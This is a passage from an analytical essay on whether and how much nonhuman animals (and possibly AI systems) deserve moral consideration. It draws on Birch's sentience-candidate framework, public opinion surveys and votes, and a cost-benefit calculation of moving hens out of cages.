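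Under Birch's first principle, suffering is gratuitous if it comes from an indefensible activity, or if the people responsible for a defensible one fail to take proportionate precautions. Torturing a dog for fun is indefensible on every reasonable view, so the torturer has to stop. Farming and medical research are defensible on at least one reasonable view, so the dispute is about what precautions to take. An owner who follows all the vet's advice does enough for a sick pet, even if the pet still suffers.

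Birch considered asking people to reduce animal suffering as much as is reasonably possible, a phrase from several earlier proposals. He rejected this standard as too demanding to win agreement. It is reasonably possible to give up driving, which would spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that everyone should.

This principle is a rule for how to act, unlike the bare claim that animals count for something. But it has two limits as a case for minimum consideration. First, Birch's consensus covers conduct and leaves the reasons open, so a Kantian who gives piglets a painkiller to protect his own humanity obeys the principle without giving the piglets any moral consideration. Second, Birch says little about how much precaution is enough. He calls principles of this sort "very thin" and admits that people could accept them and still defend low-welfare farming as an economic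 necessity.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, ask instead why the shared principle should focus on suffering, when reasonable people also care about autonomy, tradition and religious commandments. They say Birch could equally have prohibited gratuitous violations of any reasonable ethical view. That seems a fair criticism of his choice, but adding those duties to the principle would not remove suffering from it.

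A case in Sebo's *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves* (2022) gives a better idea of how much weight to give nonhumans. A fawn has fallen through the cover of your swimming pool and is drowning. You can pull it out safely, but you may ruin a new outfit and be late for work. Sebo expects many people to agree that you should save the fawn. Some would say so because you can prevent a death without a significant sacrifice, and others because you built the pool and left a gap in the fence. Anyone who agrees for the fawn's own sake already gives it enough effective weight to justify risking the outfit and being late. People may disagree if the fawn is drowning in a pond in the woods, because those who relied on your responsibility for the pool can say that you have no duty to save it. Birch's principle would not settle that case either, because it prohibits causing suffering but does not cover failing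 to prevent it.

### Who decides what is proportionate

Birch's second principle extends the duty to animals whose sentience is in doubt. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to work out what might harm it and what precautions might help. He judges that crabs qualify. A cook who believes that crabs feel nothing still acts recklessly or negligently by boiling them alive without considering whether to stun them first.

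The principle requires the cook to consider precautions, but sometimes the right decision will be to take none. Birch imagines scientists discovering evidence of sentience in dust mites. People might reasonably conclude that no precaution to protect the mites would be proportionate.

He doesn't want scientists or ethicists to make these decisions on everyone's behalf, because expertise can't settle how to trade one value against another. He draws a comparison with the British school closures of 2020, which scientific advisers recommended to protect hospitals. The advisers were implicitly weighing harm to children against harm to patients, without any public debate.

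His third principle is that assessments of proportionality should be informed, democratic and inclusive. He suggests citizens' panels of at least 150 randomly selected people, who would hear experts together, discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25, and then vote. A panel could add members to speak for animals. Parliament would keep the power to make laws, but would normally have good reason to follow the panel's advice.

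Suppose a panel is considering how restaurants kill crabs, and has to choose between doing nothing, requiring stunning and banning the sale of crab. Birch would have it apply four tests:

- **Permissibility in principle.** The measure must be compatible with human rights and with the public's shared values. All three options probably pass.
- **Adequacy.** It must reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible measure can. If crabs may well suffer when boiled alive, doing nothing fails.
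- **Reasonable necessity.** It must not impose costs beyond what adequacy requires. If stunning is adequate, a complete ban goes too far.
- **Consistency.** It must fit with how society handles similar risks, unless there is a good reason for the difference. If the law requires stunning for other animals, the panel would need evidence to justify an exception for crabs.

Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them, though he offers this as a proposal for debate. He trusts panels partly because he took part in public discussions of genome editing in farmed animals for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The participants noticed that breeding disease-resistant animals could entrench intensive farming. The council's expert report, published soon afterwards, treated intensive farming as already entrenched.

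Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that this would work on a large scale. Citizens would need a long time to learn the relevant science, somebody would have to choose the few options the citizens had time to discuss, and every new finding would require another meeting. Birch has partial answers. Experts would judge which animals are sentience candidates, leaving the citizens to judge values, and organisers would publish the options early so that outsiders could force other options onto the list.

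Their more serious worry is that a panel of humans would favour humans. Birch accepts that a panel might decline to add anyone to represent animals, but he thinks the public will have more confidence in a wider moral circle if people choose it freely. This limits what his argument can establish, because a panel can turn concern for crabs into a rule only if people already have that concern. If its members gave a crab's suffering a trillionth of the weight of a human's, even the cheapest stunning device would look disproportionate to them.

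### A small chance of mattering

The fourth argument is for people who are unsure whether a being matters at all:

1. If an action has a non-negligible chance of harming a being that matters, that chance is a reason against the action.
2. Some nonhumans have a non-negligible chance of mattering.
3. So people should give those nonhumans at least some consideration when deciding what to do to them.

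Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long developed this argument for AI systems, but it applies equally to crabs and insects. Their central premise, which *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes, is that humans have a duty to consider beings with "a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious". Sebo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a being does not have to definitely matter, or even probably matter, to qualify.

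Sebo and Long set the threshold at one in a thousand. They argue that people already take risks of that size seriously. Driving drunk is usually wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. Nobody would think physicists could ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that their experiment would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. They report that philosophers usually place the limit for negligible risks much lower, between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. Sebo and Long chose a higher figure to be generous to sceptics, but would prefer a lower one.

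Not everyone accepts their figure. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) points out that some people might ignore any being with less than a 1 percent chance of mattering, while others might give at least some consideration to any being with a chance above zero. The introduction to Sebo's article for Next Big Idea Club leans towards the second position, since it recommends caution if there is "any chance" that an entity is morally significant. Under that position, almost everything would get some consideration, because almost nothing has exactly zero chance of mattering.

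The threshold determines which beings get considered, not how much their interests count. Sebo and Long describe two ways to proceed once a being passes the threshold. A precautionary approach treats the being as if it were conscious, while an expected-value approach multiplies its interests by the probability that it is. Suppose a creature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, and its suffering would matter as much as a human's if it were. Under the expected-value approach, the shopper who would pay $10,000 for the stranger should pay up to $10 for this creature. If its suffering would matter only a thousandth as much as a human's, the figure falls to one cent.

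Considering a being can also leave a decision unchanged. Sebo and Long imagine a being with a one-in-forty chance of mattering, and an action with a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it does matter. The combined risk is one in 1,600, which is below their threshold, so people may ignore it once they have checked. By itself, the argument supports a duty to check and some weight above zero. Whether that weight is large enough to act on depends on the probability and the stakes. Very small chances spread over very large numbers of beings raise a separate problem.

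Few people seriously doubt that hens can suffer, so the remaining uncertainty about hens is moral. Sebo argues that every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes, and that people have more often excluded beings who matter than included beings who don't. Someone who is 95 percent confident in Carruthers's theory should therefore take seriously the 5 percent chance that it is wrong. If weights can be multiplied by confidence in a moral theory, as they can by the probability of sentience, even 5 percent gives a hen an effective weight above zero. Philosophers disagree about whether moral theories can be put on a common scale, and a convinced follower of Carruthers may be much more than 95 percent sure.

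### Doubts about crabs and insects

Some of the best evidence for sentience in simpler animals comes from the trade-offs they make. A hermit crab that receives electric shocks in its shell will weigh the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell before abandoning it. Birch takes this to suggest that the crab represents the value of what it could lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program weighs a bishop against control of the board without feeling anything, and that humans make many unconscious adjustments to stay upright. The crab's trade-off might not involve feeling either.

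They also question Birch's use of anatomy. He counts all adult insects as sentience candidates because they have a central complex, a brain structure he compares to the vertebrate midbrain. He leaves out larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed. But many theories link consciousness to the connections between parts of the brain, and on those theories the presence of one structure may be very weak evidence of consciousness. Birch concedes that another group of experts could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

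Under Birch's standard, these doubts don't rule out consideration for insects, because he asks only for a realistic possibility that they are sentient. He does require positive evidence for that possibility, since nobody can conclusively rule out sentience in anything, and he excludes plants and single-celled organisms on this basis. He puts spiders and insect larvae in a middle category, investigation priorities, where he recommends more research before designing precautions.

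This makes Birch stricter than Sebo and Long about animals that scientists know almost nothing about. He won't yet call such an animal a sentience candidate, whereas their approach may include it because nobody can confidently put its chance of being sentient below one in a thousand. His standard is harder to apply consistently because it relies on judgement about which theories are credible, but theirs requires a probability that nobody knows how to calculate with much confidence. Under either standard, doubts about whether the hermit crab is sentient reduce the weight it should receive, but not to zero.

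### Caution on behalf of humans

Birch and Sebo both recommend erring on the side of caution. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this advice is empty until someone specifies which error to avoid. Suppose there is suggestive evidence that fish feel pain when caught. Caution could mean restricting fishing, if the main aim is to avoid hurting fish, or waiting for stronger evidence, if the main aim is to avoid harming the people who catch and eat fish or interfering with their freedom.

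Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find the second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who argued that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. If speculative harms were enough to justify restrictions, Mill's principle would protect very little, because a Catholic majority could ban Protestant worship by claiming that it harmed Catholics. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore read Mill as placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty, whereas Birch places it on whoever wants to do something that might hurt a sentience candidate. They see no reason why either rule should always take priority.

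Birch's book appeared before this criticism, but it contains much of a reply. He argues that wrongly denying a being's sentience tends to be worse than wrongly presuming it. His example is Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly presumed that she was unconscious. They gave her a feeding tube without explaining it, and she later described frightening and painful treatment. People tend to do terrible harm to a sentient being when they deny its sentience. Protecting a being that feels nothing may waste money and attention, but he thinks the damage is often less serious and easier to control.

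Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are not persuaded by the general claim. Which error is worse depends on how often each occurs and how much harm it does, which depends on the disputed science. We cannot tell from one patient's ordeal how to weigh an insect's possible suffering against a restriction on human freedom. Sebo and Long think that wrongly excluding a being is probably the worse mistake, partly because humans have an incentive to see other creatures as objects to use. But they accept that both mistakes are harmful, and suggest giving less weight to the interests of beings that are less likely to be conscious and looking for policies that also help humans.

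Birch's better answer is his set of proportionality tests. He says that weak evidence cannot justify radical measures, and he uses a consistency test to check whether a precaution would create a new danger serious enough to justify undoing the precaution. If there are grave risks on both sides, he recommends looking for a response proportionate to both. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that he might agree with them about severe restrictions on liberty.

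Their objection is therefore strongest when protecting animals would place a heavy burden on people. Requiring fishers to kill their catch quickly instead of letting it suffocate would restrict their freedom only slightly, so even someone who gives human liberty heavy weight could accept the rule on fairly modest evidence that fish feel pain. But closing a fishery that supports a whole town would bring the two kinds of caution into conflict. If no compromise protects both the fish and the town, Birch would have the panel decide which risk is worse.

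## How many people accept that nonhumans count?

If a panel had to choose between the fish and the town, its decision would depend on how many members already thought fish mattered at all, and on how much they would give up to protect the fish.

A moral claim can be widely acceptable in three senses. People may say they agree with it when asked. People with different moral outlooks may be able to agree to it for their own reasons, as Birch argues they can about gratuitous suffering. Or people may accept the costs that follow from it, such as more expensive eggs. Opinion surveys show what people say, while purchases and votes show which costs they accept. Polls can't settle whether people with different outlooks could agree, because that depends on what each outlook implies.

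### What people say when asked

In May 2015 Gallup, the American polling company, read 497 adults three statements about animals and asked which came closest to their view (Jones and Saad, *Gallup Poll Social Series*, 2015). Thirty-two percent chose the statement that animals should have "the exact same rights as people" not to be harmed or exploited. Sixty-two percent chose the statement that animals deserve "some protection" but that people may still use them for human benefit. Only 3 percent chose the statement that animals "don't need much protection" because they are just animals. The margin of error was five percentage points.

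In both 2003 and 2008, 25 percent had chosen equal rights and 3 percent had chosen the lowest option. Support for equal rights therefore grew as support for the middle option fell. *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People* (Riffkin, 2015) reports that support for equal rights rose in all major demographic groups. Women were more likely than men to favor equal rights, and Democrats more likely than Republicans, but younger and older Americans barely differed.

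The middle option resembles minimum consideration, but it is vaguer. Someone could choose it because cruelty upsets onlookers rather than for the animal's own sake, and the question leaves out what people would have to give up to protect animals. The lowest option is also too mild to identify people who give animals no consideration, since someone who thinks animals don't need *much* protection may still think they need a little.

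The answers about equal rights are hard to take literally. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* compared them with a 2012 Gallup poll in which 5 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian. Even if every vegetarian chose equal rights, most people who chose it ate meat. They may have meant only that animals have as much right as people to be spared cruelty.

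In the 2003 Gallup poll, 96 percent of Americans wanted at least some protection for animals, and a clear majority favoured strict laws on the treatment of farm animals. But most opposed banning medical research and product testing on animals, and a larger majority opposed banning all types of hunting. This is roughly how people would answer if they gave animals some weight but did not want to give up using them.

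Europeans express similar concern about farmed animals. The European Commission's *Attitudes des Européens à l’égard du bien-être animal* (2023) summarises a Eurobarometer survey of 26,376 people in all 27 EU countries, most of them interviewed face to face in March 2023. Ninety-one percent said it was important to protect the welfare of animals such as pigs, cattle and poultry so that they have decent living conditions, including 52 percent who said it was very important. One percent said it was not at all important. Eighty-four percent thought that farmed animals in their country should be better protected than they are now. Support for better protection was lowest in Romania, at 69 percent.

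In 2015, 94 percent had said that protecting farmed animals was important, a result that the European Parliament Think Tank's *Public attitude to animal welfare* (2016) also reports. The small fall since then may not reflect a change in opinion, because the Commission altered the question slightly and the United Kingdom, which has a strong tradition of animal welfare law, had left the EU.

*Socio-economic analysis of the EU citizens’ attitudes toward farmed animal welfare* (Riuzzi, Contiero and colleagues, 2025) sorted the same respondents into groups by their answers to twelve of the questions. About 74 percent belonged to groups that showed strong concern on at least ten of the twelve, and 6 percent to groups that showed it on three or fewer. Most respondents were therefore concerned about many issues rather than just one.

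Some of the questions made it easy to agree, however. Interviewers asked how important various measures were for meeting "our ethical responsibilities to animals", which assumes that people have such responsibilities. It is also awkward to tell an interviewer at your door that you don't care how pigs live.

Two other studies come closer to asking whether animals matter for their own sake. Owe and colleagues report a 2018 study by the economist Olof Johansson-Stenman, who found that only 4 percent of Swedish adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value. Another 43.5 percent valued it less than human welfare, 49.3 percent valued the two equally, and 3.2 percent valued animal welfare more. This is the most direct evidence that nearly everyone in at least one country rejects a weight of zero. It does not show that they would all accept an effective weight, because "less than human welfare" could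 mean any weight from a trillionth of that given to human welfare to just under an equal weight.

In 2015, the conservation researcher Jeremy Bruskotter and his colleagues asked people whether wildlife has intrinsic value. Owe and colleagues report that 82 percent of adults in Ohio believed it does, as did 81 percent in a separate survey of the whole United States. Ohio State University's *Does nature have intrinsic value?* puts the figure at over 90 percent among Ohioans who strongly identified as conservationists, and asks why society so often behaves as if nature had no such value.

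The people in these surveys all live in the United States or the EU, which together have about a tenth of the world's population. Some weaker evidence suggests agreement elsewhere. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose preamble recognises the intrinsic value of biodiversity, and Owe and colleagues take documents of this kind to suggest broad human support. But a government's decision to ratify a treaty may not reflect what its citizens think, and a government can value the variety of species without valuing individual animals.

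### Who gives animals nothing

In these surveys, about one in twenty-five people or fewer openly reject even minimal consideration when asked about animals' welfare or protection. Nearly one in five did not agree that wildlife has intrinsic value, though some of them may have been unsure or unfamiliar with the phrase.

Researchers know more about who cares most about animals than about who doesn't care at all. Owe and colleagues list studies that found stronger concern for animals among people who are affluent, politically liberal or secular, who face less discrimination, who hold egalitarian views about race and gender, or who eat no meat. Riuzzi and colleagues found more concern among women, well-educated people and those in regular contact with companion animals. These are differences of degree, so a conservative man who has never owned a pet may care less than average about hens and still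 give them an effective weight.

People are more sharply divided about wild animals. A study of all fifty American states grouped people by their values about wildlife. "Traditionalists" think wildlife exists mainly for people to use and manage, while "mutualists" see wild animals as something like members of an extended community. Ohio State University reports that 28 percent of Americans are traditionalists and 35 percent are mutualists. In a 2018 survey, nearly 60 percent of residents of states such as Wyoming and Alabama agreed that coyotes that kill pets should be killed, compared with about 30 percent in states such as California and Massachusetts. People who agree may still think a coyote counts for something, since killing it could protect other dogs and cats, which also count.

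Professional philosophers are a useful comparison because they have usually met the arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020 and published the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). About 48 percent said it is permissible to eat both meat and animal products in ordinary circumstances, about 26 percent accepted animal products but not meat, and 18 percent accepted neither. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask whether animals count at all, and a philosopher can defend eating meat and still think that they do. Kagan, for instance, ranks animals below people but is horrified by how people treat them.

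### When people must choose between humans and animals

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom asked 622 children and adults whether to save humans or animals in dilemmas that varied the numbers of each. Almost all adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children, who were aged five to nine, valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person.

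The adults' choices are hard to reconcile with the polls in which a third of Americans, or half of Swedes, rated animals as equal to people. Someone who believes in equal consideration can save one person over one dog because the person has more to lose, but it is harder to explain saving one person over 100 dogs this way. Each study had different participants, so the results cannot show that individuals contradicted themselves. Still, the contrast suggests that many people who call animals and humans equal do not mean that they would trade human lives for animals' lives.

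The choices do not show that the adults gave dogs a negligible weight either. If they were comparing totals, they valued a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human's, which could still be enough to justify paying an extra dollar for eggs. But they may not have been comparing totals. Regan thought dogs had rights, yet in his lifeboat case he would have sacrificed a million of them to save the humans.

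Caviola, Stefan Schubert, Kahane and Nadira Faber tested whether people put humans first because they think humans have richer minds and therefore more at stake. In *Humans First* (2022), which covers six studies with 2,217 participants, most participants gave priority to humans even over animals described as having equal or greater mental capacities. Participants did give more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they treated those capacities as more important for animals than for humans.

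Many participants also thought that every species should put its own members first. On that view, a person can favour humans as a parent favours their own child, without believing that humans are worth more or that the animal is worth nothing.

Caviola and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow the slogan Nozick discussed, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". In ten studies with 4,662 participants, they asked whether it was acceptable to harm a few individuals to save a larger number of the same kind. Participants accepted this more readily for animals than for humans. They were most reluctant to harm humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and finally inanimate objects. Pigs therefore counted for more than objects but less than dogs, although pigs are hardly less intelligent than dogs.

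### From dogs to insects and AI systems

Opinion polls seem to contradict this ranking, but their answers combine how much an animal matters to people with how badly off they think it is, whereas the experiments held the harm constant. People can love dogs and still worry little about how their neighbours treat them. When Gallup asked another 527 Americans in 2015 how concerned they were about the treatment of various animals, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned about household pets, 54 percent about livestock and 67 percent about animals used in research. In the 2023 Eurobarometer, 74 percent wanted better protection for pets and 84 percent for farmed animals. The European Commission's summary suggests that respondents thought farmed animals had worse living conditions than pets.

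How people use an animal can also affect how much they think it matters. In a 2010 experiment, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some participants dried beef to eat and others nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Owe and colleagues add that a person may value a pig more after thinking of it as "a pig" than as "pork", and still more if it has a name. If so, people may give farmed animals low moral status partly because they eat them, which would make that low status weak evidence of what the animals deserve.

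Fewer people accept that fish and insects count. Eurobarometer interviewers named pigs, cattle and poultry as examples of farmed animals, so respondents may not have been thinking of fish. In the survey of philosophers, which covered which beings are conscious and not how much they count, about 89 percent thought that cats are conscious, compared with 65 percent for fish, 35 percent for flies and 24 percent for worms. Only 3 percent thought that any AI system of the time was conscious, but 39 percent thought that some future system would be. Some philosophers who doubt that flies are conscious would still give them some weight as a precaution, so these figures may understate support for considering them.

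Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed the US public about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) describe three rounds with 3,500 respondents in total. In 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but 38 percent supported giving them legal rights. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) interprets these results as public agreement that sentient AIs deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans.

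That agreement applies only if an AI is sentient, and many respondents do not think any AI is. People who do not expect to encounter a sentient AI give up nothing by agreeing to respect one. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the round from late 2024, which included a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. Seventeen percent believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45 percent believed they did not, and the rest were unsure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 40 percent were unsure.

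Sixty-six percent of the same sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. Some supporters may want to prevent machines from suffering, but others may fear what such machines would do to humans, so not all of this support can be counted as concern for AI systems.

The numbers also depend on who answers and how researchers count. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research, and found significant differences on 82 percent of items. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, and only 57 percent supported the ban. The AIMS percentages also leave out anyone who answers "No opinion", which could make agreement look more common than it is. Another reason for caution, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, is that an earlier Sentience Institute survey about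 factory farming failed to replicate.

### What people say they would pay

Support is lower when a question mentions money. The 2023 Eurobarometer asked people whether they would pay more for products from farms that respect animal welfare. Sixty percent said yes and 37 percent said no, although only 8 percent had said that the welfare of farmed animals was unimportant. *Farm animal welfare what consumers want* (2024), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, found that about 70 percent would pay more. The table shows how much more people would pay, with BEUC's figures converted into shares of all respondents.

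| Most that people would pay | Eurobarometer 2015 | Eurobarometer 2023 | BEUC 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% extra | 35% | 26% | about 35% |
| Up to 10% extra | 16% | 20% | about 21% |
| Up to 20% extra | 5% | 8% | about 8% |
| More than 20% extra | 3% | 6% | about 6% |
| Any extra amount | 59% | 60% | about 70% |

If a carton of eggs from caged hens costs $4, the extra dollar for the cage-free carton is a 25 percent premium. Only about 6 percent of Europeans say they would pay a premium of more than 20 percent, but a majority say they would pay 5 percent, which is 20 cents on this carton. Anyone who would pay that for the hens' sake meets the minimum.

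Some people who say they would pay more for higher-welfare food may have motives other than concern for animals. Shoppers often expect such food to be tastier or healthier, and the surveys did not ask them to set this aside. Nor does refusing to pay show that someone gives hens no moral weight. About 17 percent of BEUC's respondents had serious difficulty affording meat. Others may buy no animal products, or believe that the government should pay for better farms. DairyReporter's *Consumers want better animal welfare, but are they willing to pay* (2024) reports that 74 percent wanted the EU to give farmers money to raise their standards.

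Egg producers usually kill male chicks on the day they hatch, because males do not lay. In the 2023 Eurobarometer, three-quarters of Europeans found this unacceptable, and half said it should stop even if eggs became more expensive. BEUC asked about giving farmed animals the best possible welfare even if that meant paying more, and 53 percent agreed, 18 percent disagreed and the rest had no opinion. Neither question specified a price, so some respondents might change their minds once they saw one.

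Shopping habits are a harder test. Only 28 percent of Europeans say they look for animal welfare labels most of the time when buying food, and another 32 percent say they sometimes do. About a third do not want more information about how farmed animals live, perhaps because they trust farmers or would rather not know.

In the representative AIMS sample, 90 percent of Americans ate meat and 3 percent were vegetarian or vegan. Eating meat is compatible with minimum consideration, since a meat eater can avoid the worst farms or buy from better ones. But nearly all American chickens and eggs come from large industrial operations, so most people who eat them buy from the kind of farm they tell pollsters they want to reform.

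### How people vote

People sometimes vote for higher animal welfare standards than they choose as shoppers. In November 2018, about 63 percent of California voters backed Proposition 12, which set minimum space requirements for laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms that did not meet them. Massachusetts had passed a similar measure two years earlier with about 78 percent of the vote. Most eggs sold in the United States at the time came from caged hens.

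Economists call this the vote-buy gap. One explanation is hypocrisy, or at least inattention, because voters may not think about the price of eggs until the law takes effect. Another is that the two choices have different results. A shopper who pays an extra dollar helps very few hens, and other farms can go on selling cheaper eggs to everyone else. A ballot measure binds all shoppers and producers, so someone who would not pay a dollar to help one hen for two weeks might gladly pay it as part of a change that helps millions. If the second explanation is right, purchases understate the weight people give to animals, and votes are a better measure of it.

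Votes also show the limits of public support. In September 2022, about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming. It would have required all farms to match the standards of a leading Swiss organic label within 25 years and applied similar rules to imported food. That February, about 79 percent of Swiss voters had rejected a ban on experiments on animals and humans. In 2024, about 85 percent of voters in California's Sonoma County, a farming area north of San Francisco, rejected a ban on large animal farms.

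Under California's Proposition 12, people could still buy eggs and pork at somewhat higher prices, whereas the measures that failed would have closed farms, stopped research or changed most of the meat on sale. This pattern fits a public that gives animals limited weight, but enough to affect how it votes. It would also fit voters who expected Proposition 12 to cost them almost nothing. Swiss voters could have cared about hens and still voted no in their referendum, either because they thought the law already did enough, since Switzerland had banned battery cages decades earlier, or because they thought organic standards for every farm would make food too expensive.

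## How much weight does it take to change a decision?

A voter can care about hens and still reject a reform that costs too much. The most a voter should be willing to pay depends partly on how much weight the hens get. For example, the shopper with two cartons of eggs would pay $10,000 to spare a stranger two weeks of confinement. Buying the cage-free carton spares a hen two equally bad weeks for one dollar, a ten-thousandth as much. The shopper should therefore buy it if the hen counts for more than one ten-thousandth as much as the stranger.

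### The threshold weight

The example stipulates that the hen suffers as much as the stranger would. In a real decision, a hen's interests might weigh less than a human's because she may not be sentient, or because her best and worst experiences may be less intense, which would give her a smaller welfare range. People like Kagan would add a status discount. Multiplying these factors gives her moral weight, *w*:

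*w* = probability of sentience × welfare range × status discount

A tenfold status discount multiplies the weight by 0.1, and someone who rejects such discounts multiplies it by 1. An action is worth taking when

*w* × *n* × *d* > *c*

where *n* is the number of animals affected, *d* is the improvement in each animal's welfare, and *c* is the cost to humans. The unit on both sides is a year of healthy life. A *d* of 0.1 means that an animal gains a tenth of the difference between a neutral year and a healthy one, by its own standards, and the welfare range converts this gain into human terms. Rearranging the formula gives the threshold weight, the smallest weight at which the action is worth its cost:

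threshold weight = *c* / (*n* × *d*)

Suppose a reform would move a million hens out of cages for a year, with a *d* of 0.1 for each hen, and humans would lose the equivalent of 50 healthy years as a result. The hens gain 100,000 years by their own standards, so the threshold weight is 50 divided by 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. If hens have an 80 percent chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.3, their weight before any status discount is 0.24, which is 480 times the threshold. Someone who accepts these figures can reject the reform only by discounting hens more than 480-fold because of what they are.

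Calculating the threshold doesn't require a theory of hens' minds, and anyone who rejects the reform can use it to see how much weight they are implicitly giving the hens. Regan would refuse to weigh cages against the price of eggs. But people who think cheaper eggs can justify cages are already making that comparison, even if they don't use numbers.

### What it costs to move a hen

*Egg Cost Myths We Are No Longer Buying* (Tomkins Wisner, 2025) puts the extra cost of producing cage-free eggs at 19 cents a dozen, or 25 percent. The article comes from The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, but its percentage is not obviously too low, since American egg producers surveyed in Caputo (2023) estimated the increase at 8 to 19 percent or more. The egg industry partly funded that study, according to Southeast AgNet's *Study Shows Transition to Cage-Free Eggs Comes With Problems* (2023).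 For a hen that lays 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, 19 cents a dozen comes to $4.75 a year.

Shoppers usually pay a bigger premium. USDA (2025), a market report from the US Department of Agriculture, lists average advertised prices of $2.28 for a dozen conventional caged eggs and $2.98 for barn or aviary eggs, a gap of 70 cents. Tomkins Wisner reports gaps of $1 to $2.50 at major retailers and attributes them to the retailers' mark-ups. In Michigan, where shops may not sell eggs from caged hens, Target charged $2.99 for a cage-free carton that cost $4.69 in Chicago.

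The retailer gains what the shopper pays in mark-up, so the mark-up mostly cancels out for humans as a whole. A legislator deciding whether to ban cages should therefore use a figure closer to 19 cents, while a shopper choosing a carton has to count the full price gap.

Producers also have to pay long before they sell any eggs. Agriculture Dive reports that cage-free equipment can cost over $40 per bird, or over $40 million for a farm with a million hens, and Southeast AgNet says producers have had trouble getting the money. The switch may also harm the environment. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026), in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, found that rules against cages could require more hens to produce the same number of eggs. According to Oxford Martin School's *100% organic free-range egg production could have negative consequences for climate*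 (2026), a complete switch to organic free-range production would raise emissions. A full calculation would include the harm from those emissions and any suffering of the additional hens.

To compare dollars with years of life, we need a dollar value for a year. Sebo notes that cost-benefit analysts value a human life at about $10 million. If saving a life adds about 40 years, each year is worth $250,000. Each extra cent on a dozen eggs is then equivalent to one human year per million hens, so 19 cents is equivalent to 19 years, and the 50 years in the example are equivalent to 50 cents a dozen. For a single hen, 19 cents a dozen comes to $4.75 a year, which is worth about ten minutes of human life.

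### What the hen gains

Welfare Footprint, a research organisation, estimates how long an average hen spends in pain in each type of housing. It counts psychological distress as pain, including the frustration of having no nest. It sorts pain into four levels. A hen can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain leaves her able to eat and forage, but she probably won't dustbathe. Disabling pain prevents all enjoyment, and excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds. If a condition affects 70 percent of a flock and causes each affected hen ten hours of disabling pain, it adds seven hours of disabling pain to the average hen's total.

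*Welfare Footprint Project*, an introduction to the method, reports that moving a hen from a conventional cage to an aviary (an indoor system without cages) spares her 4,645 hours of annoying pain, 2,313 hours of hurtful pain and 275 hours of disabling pain over a laying life of 40 to 60 weeks. The total exceeds the hours a hen is awake in that time, presumably because she can suffer from several harms at once. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* reports that the move cuts annoying pain by 70 percent, hurtful pain by 57 percent and disabling pain by 63 percent. Excruciating pain lasts about three minutes in either system.

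Calculating *d* from these hours requires a judgment about how bad each kind of pain is. Suppose an hour of disabling pain is as bad for a hen as a healthy hour is good, hurtful pain is a tenth as bad as disabling pain, and annoying pain is a hundredth as bad. The move then prevents the equivalent of about 550 hours of disabling pain, which is roughly a tenth of the time a hen is awake in 50 weeks, so *d* is about 0.1.

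The table applies this figure to several prices. The last column shows how large a status discount would rule out the reform if hens otherwise had a weight of 0.24.

| Extra cost per dozen | Human years per million hens | Threshold weight | Status discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 cents (production cost) | 19 | 1 in 5,300 | about 1,260-fold |
| 50 cents (the example above) | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 480-fold |
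| 70 cents (gap in advertised prices) | 70 | 1 in 1,400 | about 340-fold |
| $1 (the shopper's carton) | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 240-fold |
| $2.50 (largest retail gap) | 250 | 1 in 400 | 96-fold |

The shopper's threshold is ten times higher here than in the original example because an aviary removes only part of a hen's suffering.

The number of hens doesn't affect these thresholds, because the cost rises in proportion. According to USDA, the American cage-free flock grew from 136 million hens in August 2025 to about 149 million by July 2026 (USDA 2026). The threshold for moving those 13 million hens is the same as for moving one. Each hen gains about five weeks of healthy life, by her own standards, for ten minutes' worth of human life, so the case doesn't depend on adding up tiny benefits to many animals.

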